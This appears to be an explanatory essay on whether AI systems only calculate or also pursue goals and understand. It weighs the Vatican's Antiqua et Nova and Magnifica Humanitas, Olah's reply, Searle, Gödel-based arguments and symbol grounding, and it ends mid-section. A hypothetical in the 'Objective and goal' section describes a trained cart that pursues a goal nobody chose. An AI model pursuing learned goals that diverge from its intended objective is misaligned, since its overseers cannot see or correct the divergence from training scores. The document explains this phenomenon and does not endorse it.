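# Do AI systems only calculate, only imitate people, or also pursue goals and understand?

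## The claim that AI only calculates, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds. John McCarthy, a computer scientist who organised an early AI workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The best-known AI systems today are language models. These are neural networks (large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers) that learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and operate other software through text. Some people hold that these systems only calculate, or that they repeat what people have written. Others think that at least some of them also pursue goals and understand things.

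### Two Vatican texts

The Catholic Church's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, gives one of the fullest statements of the sceptical view. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote the note, which Pope Francis approved and which is dated 28 January 2025. Paragraph 30 grants that AI can imitate some products of human intelligence, and says it works by "performing tasks, achieving goals, or making decisions based on quantitative data and computational logic". Quantitative data means information in numbers. Computational logic means the step-by-step rules by which a computer turns numbers into other numbers. This is different from valid reasoning in the text that a system produces.

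The argument behind that sentence starts in paragraph 8, where the Vatican describes present systems as "narrow", each with a limited job such as translating, forecasting a storm's path or classifying images. Most of them find patterns in large collections of data and work by statistical inference, not logical deduction. In paragraph 10, the Vatican says that "intelligence" in a human being is a faculty of the whole person, while in AI the word refers to functions, often on the assumption that a machine can replicate the mind's activities as a series of digital steps. Paragraph 11 gives the example of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican objects that such a test does not cover how the machine arrives at its answers, or emotion, creativity and moral and religious sense. Paragraph 12 concludes that AI can perform tasks but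 cannot think. A footnote allows the word "thinking" for machines if it means "calculative" thinking.

Paragraph 30 does not contain the word "only", but paragraph 31 states that AI remains "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework". The reason given is that human intelligence develops through a body, emotions, relationships and a personal history, whereas AI has no body and learns from datasets, some of which record human experience. Paragraph 32 adds that AI's computing covers only a fraction of what the mind can do, and that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships.

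The word "currently" leaves the matter open for later systems. But according to a footnote to paragraph 10, even a future AI with general abilities that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". By that standard, no performance could count as evidence of thought. Experiments can therefore test only part of the Vatican's position, and the part they can't test needs separate treatment.

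Paragraph 8 (statistical inference) and paragraph 30 (computational logic) are better read as describing the same machine at different levels than as contradicting each other. Deduction gives conclusions that must be true if the premises are: all whales are mammals, this animal is a whale, so it is a mammal. Statistical inference gives conclusions that past cases make likely. Suppose that 97% of earlier emails with a certain phrase were junk, so a spam filter discards the next one. The filter counts, divides and compares 0.97 with a threshold. Each step follows an exact rule, but the conclusion is a guess. "Logical-mathematical" therefore describes the steps accurately, but it is misleading if it suggests a machine that reasons from axioms.

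Francis's successor, Leo XIV, addressed the subject in his first encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *RTMH* quotes the two paragraphs in which Leo describes AI. In paragraph 98, Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that everyone, including the designers, has only a limited understanding of how the systems work. He says developers "cultivate" the systems more than they build them, by creating a framework within which the intelligence grows, and that the systems' internal representations and computational processes remain unknown for now.

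Leo is far more confident in paragraph 99. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and that their power is "entirely tied to data processing". He says they have no experiences, body, joy, pain or moral conscience. In his view, they "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He calls their learning a statistical adaptation to data and feedback, without inner growth.

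Part of paragraph 99 can be defended without knowing what happens inside a language model. Language models have no childhood and no friendships in the human sense, and nobody needs to inspect their internal numbers to establish that. If understanding requires such a life, they do not understand. But the claim that they "merely imitate" is about how their behaviour comes about, which depends on the processes that paragraph 98 describes as unknown. It is unclear how someone who does not know those processes could know that the claim is true.

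Critics made a similar point soon after publication. According to thezvi, paragraph 99 consists largely of assertions on matters where other people strongly believe the opposite. He also quotes the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball, who called the encyclical's position an "axiomatic denial of AI cognition". According to Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, Yuval Levin found the encyclical's definition of AI, which lists what AI is not, too narrow and dismissive.

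Leo has kept to the position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, reports a speech of 25 September in which he said that AI systems can correlate data but cannot answer questions about the meaning of human life, which he sees as rooted in lived experience. On 30 October he repeated part of paragraph 99 to a gathering of AI experts at the Vatican, under the heading that machines are "tools, not persons". Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he also concluded that legal personhood for AI would obscure the responsibility of the people who make it. Some people support the view on grounds that are not theological. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose research compares human and machine intelligence, was a guest that day and endorsed all the main points of the speech in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026).

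### Olah's reply

Christopher Olah described AI differently at the encyclical's own launch. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and leads a team there that studies the internal structure of such models. In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) said that AI models are "not the cold, calculating robots we were promised". He explained that people design every part of a bridge or an aeroplane, but grow AI models on a structure "roughly modeled after the brain" and on a vast inheritance of human thought and speech. The word "roughly" appears in the text that Anthropic (2026) published but not in the Vatican's copy. "They are made from us, from our words," Olah said, and he compared the result to bringing a fictional character to life.

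Olah openly agreed with Leo that the systems remain mysterious even to those who train them. He did not mention paragraph 99, and he did not deny that the systems calculate, since he described the machinery behind them as the work of mathematics, programming and science. In his phrase, "calculating" describes character, as in a cold and calculating person, while the Vatican's "computational" describes method. A system could therefore be warm in conversation even if its every step were arithmetic. The two sides are closer on the role of human words than they sound, because the 2025 note also describes AI as learning from recorded human experience.

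The disagreement is over what the calculation produces. Olah said that his team keeps finding evidence of introspection, as well as internal states that "functionally mirror" emotions. He also said he does not know what this means. His company sells the systems he was describing, and he began the same speech by warning that commercial pressure influences every leading AI laboratory, including his own. That is a reason to judge the findings by the experiments behind them rather than by his standing.

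### How a language model works

The outline of the process is not in dispute. Given the unfinished sentence "She poured the tea into the", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. Here each word might be one token. Every token has a number, say 4,812 for "tea", but the number is only a label, so token 4,812 is not twice token 2,406.

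The model then replaces each label with a list of numbers, often thousands long. The model learned these lists during training, and tokens that occur in similar contexts, such as "tea" and "coffee", tend to have similar lists. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In a typical layer, a step called attention adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for the final "the" comes to include information from "poured" and "tea". Another step multiplies each list by large tables of numbers, the model's weights, and applies a simple function to the results. The weights stay the same from one sentence to the next. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called its activations.

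At the end the model turns the list for the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual formula is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose for simplicity that only three continuations were possible, with a score of 5 for "cup", 4 for "mug" and 2 for "bowl". The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, which add up to 210.4, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The software picks a token, often by a draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and runs the process again for the next one. Whole essays and computer programs come out of this loop.

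Engineers wrote the procedure a model follows, but nobody wrote a rule that tea goes into cups. Training adjusted billions of weights until the procedure gave high probability to the words that came next in the training text. This is what Leo means by "cultivated" and Olah by "grown". It is also why people can know every arithmetic operation in a model without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

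### Two systems that fit the claim better

Every word of the sentence in paragraph 30 applies to a simple credit-scoring formula. A lender might start each applicant at 600 points, take off 60 for each missed payment, add 5 for each year the applicant has held an account, and take off 1 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use. It lends at 580 or above. An applicant with one missed payment, a twelve-year-old account and 30% of the limit in use gets 600 − 60 + 60 − 30 = 570, so the lender refuses. The inputs were already quantities before any computer processed them. Anyone can read the rule and see that the applicant would have passed with 630 without the missed payment. The lender has also written down the aim, a cut-off meant to keep bad loans rare.

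A classic chess engine is more elaborate but just as open to view. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, belonged to this family. The program represents the position on the board as numbers and generates the legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line by a formula, which in its simplest form counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Then it chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. If taking a knight gains 3 but lets the opponent take a rook, the line is worth −2, and a quiet move worth 0 is better. Checkmate gets a value above everything else, because the programmers put it there. (Many newer engines contain neural networks, and this description fits them less well.)

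Compared with these, a language model fits the sentence in one respect, because all its steps are arithmetic, but fits less well in others. A line about tea is quantitative data only in the sense that software first encodes it as numbers, which is equally true of a photograph or a song. The rules that connect tea with cups are somewhere in the weights, where no one wrote them and few people can find them. The program also has no line that sets an aim comparable to checkmate. The number that guided its first training measured how well it predicted the next token in a text, and did not directly measure whether it was helpful, finished a piece of software or told the truth.

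### Three questions in one sentence

The claim that AI only calculates involves more than one question. One is about the form of the processing, namely whether the system works by operations on numbers. Every system described here does, and inspecting the program confirms this.

Another question is where the behaviour comes from. Imitation, in the strict sense, means producing what a person would probably have produced, because of training to match human output. Language models are trained this way in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token of text written mostly by people. Developers then use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Post-training uses further examples and also reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score. A score for a program that runs, or for a proof that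 a checker accepts, does not depend on whether a person would have written it that way. The model does the same kind of arithmetic whether its behaviour comes from imitation or from reward, and how much comes from each is a factual question about its training.

The questions about goals and understanding remain, and they are difficult partly because of the words themselves. "Understanding" can mean the flexible and correct use of a concept, an internal model of the subject, or a conscious grasp of meaning. A student who applies a formula to unfamiliar problems understands it in the first sense. Someone who can find a way round a closed road using a mental map of the city understands the city in the second sense. Leo's phrase about knowing "from within" what love or work means refers to the third. Tests of behaviour and studies of activations give much more direct evidence about the first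 two senses than about the third. A system might also have one kind of understanding without another.

The dispute is about "only" and words with a similar effect, such as "merely", "entirely" and "fundamentally confined". Without them, Leo and Olah would have little to disagree about, since neither doubts that the systems process data or that human words went into them. "It adds and multiplies numbers" and "it is defending its queen" can both be true of a single run of a chess engine, so showing that a system calculates is not enough to show that it only calculates. That requires showing either that calculation rules out understanding in principle, as some philosophers have argued, or that the particular system lacks understanding when examined. "Merely imitates" needs the same kind of support, since an apprentice who begins by copying may end up able to do the work.

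### Objective and goal

In the phrase "achieving goals", a goal is an outcome that the trained system's own behaviour steers towards. It differs from an objective, which is the number that the training process pushes up or down. The two often coincide, but they don't have to.

Suppose a programmer trains a simulated delivery cart in a warehouse with several loading doors. The cart earns one point whenever it reaches the door where a lorry is waiting, and reinforcement learning makes the moves that earn points more likely. By chance, the lorry waits at door 4 in all 10,000 training runs, and the trained cart scores perfectly. Then the programmer moves the lorry to door 2, and the cart still drives to door 4. If a shelf blocks its usual aisle, it takes another aisle to door 4. The training objective was to reach the lorry, but the goal the cart learned, judging by its behaviour, was to reach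 door 4. The detour suggests that the cart had learned more than a fixed series of turns, which would have sent it into the shelf. The programmer could not have seen the difference between the objective and the goal in the training scores, because heading for the lorry and heading for door 4 earned the same points.

In paragraph 45 of its note, the Vatican holds that AI systems may follow paths that people cannot reconstruct, but ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. That is true of the chess engine, whose programmers wrote checkmate into it as the goal. The cart's programmer assigned it an objective, but it ended up with a goal that nobody had chosen. A language model goes through several rounds of training with different objectives, and then also receives instructions from its users. Finding out which goals it has, if any, requires studying the trained model.

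## Philosophical arguments: does calculating on numbers rule out understanding?

Some philosophers think we can know, without studying it, that a trained model understands nothing, because it runs a program, whatever that program does. If they are right, experiments on language models can measure how well the models imitate understanding but will never find any. Other sceptics argue from mathematical logic, from the way words get their meaning, or from the human body and soul. Some of these arguments would apply to every possible computer, others only to systems trained in a certain way.

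### The Chinese room

The best-known argument comes from John Searle, an American philosopher at Berkeley. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written programs to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could work out that he did not eat it, because its programmers had supplied a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story. Searle rejected this view, which he called "strong AI", but had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

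Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and a rulebook in English. The rules told him which characters to pass out in response to the characters that came in, and he recognised the characters only by their shapes. He did not know that the people outside regarded the incoming characters as questions and his replies as answers. If the rules were good enough, his answers in Chinese would match a native speaker's, as would his answers to questions in English, but he would understand only the English.

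The same story could be told about a language model. Given enough paper and time, a person who knew no English could do all the model's calculations for "She poured the tea into the" by hand and arrive at the number that stands for the most probable next token, without ever learning that the sentence was about tea.

Searle later put the argument into three premises, which *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in nearly this form:

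1. Programs are purely formal: they work on symbols by their shape, or syntax.
2. Human minds have contents: thoughts are about things and so have meaning, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to meaning nor suffices to produce it.

Therefore programs by themselves do not suffice to produce a mind.

Searle used the Chinese room to support the claim that syntax does not suffice for meaning. He concluded that running the right program could not be enough for thought, but he did not deny that machines can think. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he considered it an empirical question whether some other material could do the same, much like the question whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

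Searle's critics most often replied that the man is only one part of a system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system, with its rulebook, stored characters and scratch paper, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The man then contains the entire system, but he still doesn't know which characters mean "hamburger". Searle added that his opponents' only reason to credit the system with understanding was its correct answers, and that the dispute was about whether correct answers are enough.

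This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing inside him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how David Cole attacked that assumption by imagining personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not be the man's, because they come entirely from the program and its data, and his height, memories and opinions play no part. So if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, it belongs to someone or something other than the man, and his ignorance is no evidence against it. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who sides with Searle, finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could exist alongside the man's consciousness without affecting it. Cole's objection still shows that Searle has not proved that understanding is absent, although Cole gives no reason to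 think it is present.

Other critics concede that the room understands nothing, but propose putting the computer in a robot. With a camera, wheels and arms, it could learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Searle pointed out that this proposal already gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is sufficient for understanding. He also thought the robot body would not help. He imagined the man from the room sitting inside the robot's head, where the camera's signals reach him as more symbols and some of the symbols he passes out move the arms. The man doesn't know where the symbols come from or what they do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols may well be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a thought, but that this does not show that every link is wrong.

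Another objection is that a program by itself is purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical machine. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, made the point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are purely syntactic, syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe does not suffice for making a cake. Searle had tried to answer this objection in advance. He wrote that the physical powers of a particular computer are irrelevant because the same program could run on something that obviously lacks them, such as a network of water pipes with a man turning the valves.

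The argument relies heavily on that "obviously". In the room, Searle could appeal to what he would or would not understand, but no one can give such a first-person report for the pipes. Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who study the brain, compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make waves, but their frequency is far too low for the eye to detect. Similarly, someone who watches valves open and close might be seeing understanding without recognizing it, because they are watching at the wrong speed and scale.

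The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have reached no consensus on whether Searle's argument is sound. It quotes Daniel Dennett, who calls it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument", and Julian Baggini, who says it may have done permanent damage to the theory it attacked. The answer also depends on what "understand" means. Searle came to link understanding with consciousness, but a person could accept that the room has no conscious grasp of Chinese and still hold that it understands Chinese in the sense of using the language flexibly and correctly.

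### Gödel's theorem and "inherent limitations"

According to the Vatican, AI has inherent limitations because of its "logical-mathematical framework". Logicians have proved one such limitation for formal systems, which consist of starting statements, called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving other statements from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. As *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

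Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that facts about what F can prove became facts about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G for which the following holds:

G is true if and only if F does not prove G.

If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can check proofs by arithmetic. That amounts to proving "not G", so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which makes G true.

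The British philosopher John Lucas turned this theorem against the idea that the mind is a machine. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Every machine embodies a formal system, because it has a definite set of starting assumptions and types of operation.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
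3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.

Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had remarked that a person could beat only one machine at a time. Lucas thought that was enough, since anyone who says the mind is a machine must eventually say which machine it is.

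Penrose revived the argument in two books. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his 1994 version. Penrose supposes that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can know by reasoning, and defines F′ as F together with that supposition. The mathematician knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F′ is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, so she can do something F′ cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose went on to suggest that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells.

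Most logicians reject the step in which a person sees that the Gödel sentence G is true. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, lists Gödel, Turing, Hilary Putnam, George Boolos and Solomon Feferman among those who found such arguments flawed. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees that Gödel's theorems alone do not refute the view that the mind is a machine. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the formal system F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that F is consistent.

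Anyone who could see whether any given formal system is consistent could settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without proving anything. They would add the conjecture as an axiom to a weak system of arithmetic and see whether the enlarged system is consistent. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. Checking all the smaller primes proves this within the weak system, so the enlarged system contradicts itself. If the conjecture is true, the enlarged system is consistent. The same method would settle every other conjecture of the same form. Raatikainen finds no reason to believe that people have such a power. Their confidence that a system is consistent declines gradually from elementary arithmetic to set theory to theories with very strong axioms about infinity. A system might even prove everything that people could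 ever prove and be too complicated for them to judge whether it is consistent.

Lucas admitted that nobody has an absolute proof that a given machine is consistent. He later argued that people treat their contradictions as mistakes to correct, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove any statement. But people can try to be consistent without knowing that they are. Penrose's mathematician has the same difficulty, because she needs to know that her reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which was published in 1879 and stood until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose replied that only the "unassailable" truths left after mathematicians have corrected their slips count. McDermott found that standard too vague.

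The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, which Raatikainen considers conspicuously enthusiastic about these arguments, also reports Gödel's own more cautious conclusion. Gödel said in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable, but his theorem does not establish which is true.

Gödel's theorem therefore gives little support to the Vatican's claim. It describes a limit inherent in formal systems, but that limit separates AI from people only if human reasoning escapes it, and nobody has shown that it does. The theorem also restricts what a consistent system can prove, not what a computer can write. A language model's statements may contradict each other, and a model can print a Gödel sentence with the reasons for believing it, as a logic textbook does. Finally, a limit on proofs in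 arithmetic has no bearing on whether a system understands what "tea" means.

### Can words get their meaning from other words?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's case against pure symbol systems. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He compared a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting some elementary symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes" alone.

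The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes good at predicting one person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Small talk goes well, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with encouraging remarks. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

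In the argument behind the story, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Because a text contains only the expressions, they conclude that a system trained on text alone has nothing from which it could learn the relation.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus would fail at an unfamiliar practical problem. This prediction could be wrong even if their argument is right. People who live among sticks and bears write messages that contain information about them, such as that sticks snap, sharp points pierce and bears are strong. An octopus that read enough of these messages might give good advice. Bender and Koller could still reply that it did not know what its advice was about. Experiments can test the prediction, but whether the reply is right depends on what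 it takes for a word or a thought to be about something.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière took up that issue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They observed that language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of the dictionary-like symbols of older programs, and that this leaves the same puzzle of what makes a vector be about tea. They distinguished several things that people call grounding, including links to the senses and links to other words, and argued that the one that matters here is reference, a link between an internal state and a thing in the world. On the theories of reference they favour, the state must carry information about the thing, and a history of learning or selection must have given it the function of doing so.

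The information can pass through other people. Everyone alive today knows of Napoleon only from words and pictures, yet their word "Napoleon" refers to him. Mollo and Millière thought the function could come from post-training, in which human raters can reward answers for being true of the world, not just probable as text. They thought pretraining might be enough in limited domains. Older work by Fred Dretske gives this some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the mental states of most machines to counterfeit money because they lack the right history, but his theory would apparently allow for systems that acquire such a history by learning.

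Harnad's side replies that readers who know Napoleon from books have seen men, hats and horses for themselves, while a model trained only on text has seen nothing. The two sides still disagree about whether a system's words can refer to things only if the system has had some contact with the world itself, or whether the contact of the people who wrote its training text is enough.

Many current models also learn from images, and some learn from the results of actions, such as running code or moving a robot's arm. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn from text alone, so it does not cover these models. Searle would say that a digitised picture is just more symbols. Mollo and Millière agree with him that adding pictures is not enough to make a model's words refer to things, since a picture also enters the model as a vector, but they deny that pictures or a body are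 necessary. For everyone in this debate except Searle, whether a system's words refer to anything depends on what it learned from and how. Two systems could do the same kind of arithmetic and still differ in this respect, so a lack of grounding is no reason to think that calculation itself rules out understanding.

### Intellect, reason and the body

The Vatican relies on a much older account of understanding. In paragraph 14 of its note, it follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing two ways a single human intelligence works. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning towards a judgment. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which comes before argument and gives argument its basis.

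A follower of Aquinas can argue from his distinction between *ratio*, reasoning step by step, and *intellectus*, grasping a truth directly. The starting points of proofs cannot all be the conclusions of earlier proofs. People simply see, for instance, that a whole is greater than its part. They must also see that each step of a proof follows from the one before. A computer goes through steps, so at best it has a counterpart of *ratio*. Without *intellectus*, its steps are only movements of symbols, which a person who has *intellectus* can read as reasoning.

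*Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After 'Antiqua et Nova'* (2026), in the National Catholic Register, emphasizes abstraction, the ability to grasp the nature of a thing, and holds that it differs fundamentally from information processing of any complexity. Thomists often illustrate the point with triangles. Every drawn triangle has a particular size and slightly crooked sides, but someone who understands what a triangle is has grasped something exactly true of every triangle. Thomists infer that nothing material could contain this understanding, because material things are always particular. Paragraph 17 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* attributes the intellect's capacity for transcendence to the soul.

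The point about starting points is a good objection to the view that reasoning consists only of premises, but insight is not the only thing that can end the regress. A computer that derives "Socrates is mortal" from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" applies its rule without first proving that the rule is valid. Thomists will say that a person also sees why the rule is valid. If seeing this affects performance, for example by helping someone spot an invalid step in an unfamiliar proof, we can test a machine for it. If it consists in conscious insight or an act of an immaterial soul, performance cannot show whether a machine has it, and people who doubt the premise have no reason to accept the conclusion.

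The argument about the triangle leads to a similar conclusion. The words "a closed figure with three straight sides" are particular marks on a page, yet they apply to every triangle. A Thomist can answer that they do so only because someone understands them, which may be true but repeats Searle's claim about symbols.

The argument from embodiment concerns the other half of the Vatican's account of the person. In paragraphs 16 and 17, the Vatican says that spirit and matter form a single nature in human beings, and that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body. For example, a child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things and what "sorry" means by hurting someone.

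This argument has secular defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's colleague Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that formal rules could not capture key features of human mental life, which rest on a background that people never spell out. His criticism applies more to Schank's handwritten scripts than to language models, whose developers do not write such rules. Tom Ziemke has suggested that a robot with layered systems of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. The idea is that a living body has to keep itself fed, warm and whole, so food is good for a hungry animal whether or not anybody assigns it a score. If nothing is good or bad for a language model, it is hard to see how it could know what loss or love means.

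This argument is persuasive about thirst or grief, but much less so about prime numbers, grammar or tax law, which people also learn with the help of their bodies but which are not about bodies. The way people come to understand something may not be the only way to understand it. The Vatican's reason, that AI lacks a physical body, doesn't hold for robots, though no robot has to eat to stay alive. Defenders of the argument would have to say which concepts can't be understood without a body, and what kind of body is enough, to draw a general conclusion about AI.

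### One machine, several descriptions

In the early 18th century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't find an explanation either, and would see at most squirts of chemicals between the cells.

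A scientist can also describe the brain in numbers, for example by reporting that one neuron fired 40 times in the last second and that a connection has grown 5% stronger. That description can be true while the person is thinking about tea. As with the chess engine that multiplies numbers and defends its queen, a true description in numbers doesn't rule out a description of what the process represents.

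The numbers in a computer come from a description, like the numbers scientists use to describe a brain. A sceptic may object that a computer really works on its numbers, but a chip contains voltages, and engineers count a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0. When a calculator adds 7 and 5, some voltages change, 0111 and 0101 yield 1100, and the calculator gets 12. All three descriptions are true. Anyone who says that a system only manipulates numbers is already describing it one level above the physics, and needs a reason to reject higher-level descriptions.

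Searle came to think that whether something computes depends on an observer's interpretation. He said that under some interpretation, the molecules in a wall are running a word processor. Chalmers and others answered that a computer, unlike a wall, would have gone through different and suitable states if its input had been different. The same condition applies to representation. To represent tea, a pattern of activations must vary with the subject matter and affect what the system does next. It isn't enough that an observer can interpret the pattern as "tea".

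Searle objected that we have no more reason to think a computer simulation of understanding understands than to think a simulated rainstorm will get someone wet or a simulated fire will burn something down. But some simulations are also real instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator produces real sums, and two people who play on a simulated chessboard play real chess. Chalmers proposed a general test, under which a simulation really has a property if that property depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, and not on what they are made of. A simulated storm fails this test because wetness depends on water.

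Even arithmetic is a complicated example, because "adding" can mean getting sums right by a reliable procedure or knowing what a sum is. A simulation of adding is certain to keep the reliable procedure, but it may not keep the knowledge. Searle insisted that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that the symbol means 4, and Dretske held that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding with the machines' help.

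By Chalmers's test, translating a letter, checking a proof and finding a way round a closed road are like arithmetic, because a system that simulates them also does them. A simulated navigator that finds a working route, for example, has found a route. The same applies to understanding if it means flexible and correct use, or having an internal model, since both definitions refer only to what a system can do and how its states are organised. Simulated digestion, like a simulated storm, is not the real thing. It is harder to decide whether a simulation of pain, thirst or the conscious grasp of a meaning would be.

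Searle held that all mental states depend on particular chemicals, as lactation and photosynthesis do. His opponents ask what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that Searle's view seems to imply that the person would keep speaking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. Chalmers finds it implausible that a basic mental property could disappear in this way. The thought experiment makes Searle's position harder to accept but can't refute it, because nobody knows what such a patient would experience.

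### Where argument runs out

If a system could behave like a person in all circumstances without understanding anything, it is puzzling that understanding evolved. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it could not have favoured creatures that understood over creatures that processed information equally well without understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a difficulty for Searle. One possible reply is that understanding is a real by-product of the chemistry that evolution happened to use, although no behavioural test could detect it.

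Asking an AI system whether it understands doesn't settle the question. When someone asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, it answered that it did, but in the same exchange it agreed that Searle's argument applied to it. Both answers came from its training. Searle noted that people credit dogs with minds because they can't make sense of a dog's behaviour otherwise and because dogs are made of much the same stuff as people. Only the first reason could apply to a language model. How strongly its behaviour supports the claim that it consciously understands depends on what produces consciousness, and no argument described here settles that.

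None of the arguments shows that calculation rules out understanding in the other senses. But this doesn't show that AI systems understand, since every reply to Searle would apply equally to a credit-scoring formula, which understands nothing about debt. If a language model is different, it must be because of what it can do and how its internal states are organised.

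## Philosophical accounts of having a goal or making a decision

Suppose a user types "Book me the cheapest train from York to London on Friday" into an AI agent, here a language model that can operate a web browser and pay with a stored card. The agent opens a ticket site, which lists fares of £62, £48 and £31, and selects the one for £31. The site shows that this fare has sold out. The agent then opens a second site, finds a ticket for £34, buys it and tells the user it was the cheapest one left.

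Philosophers can agree on all these events and still disagree about whether the agent had the goal of getting the cheapest ticket, believed that £34 was the lowest price left, or decided to buy. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More facts about the booking would therefore not settle all of them. By comparison, a short script that sorts the fares on one site and clicks the top row stops with an error message when the £31 fare sells out.

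### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to it. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. Anyone who assumes that the booking agent wants the cheapest ticket and believes that the £31 fare has gone can predict that it will look elsewhere, although nobody could predict its next click by doing the network's arithmetic by hand.

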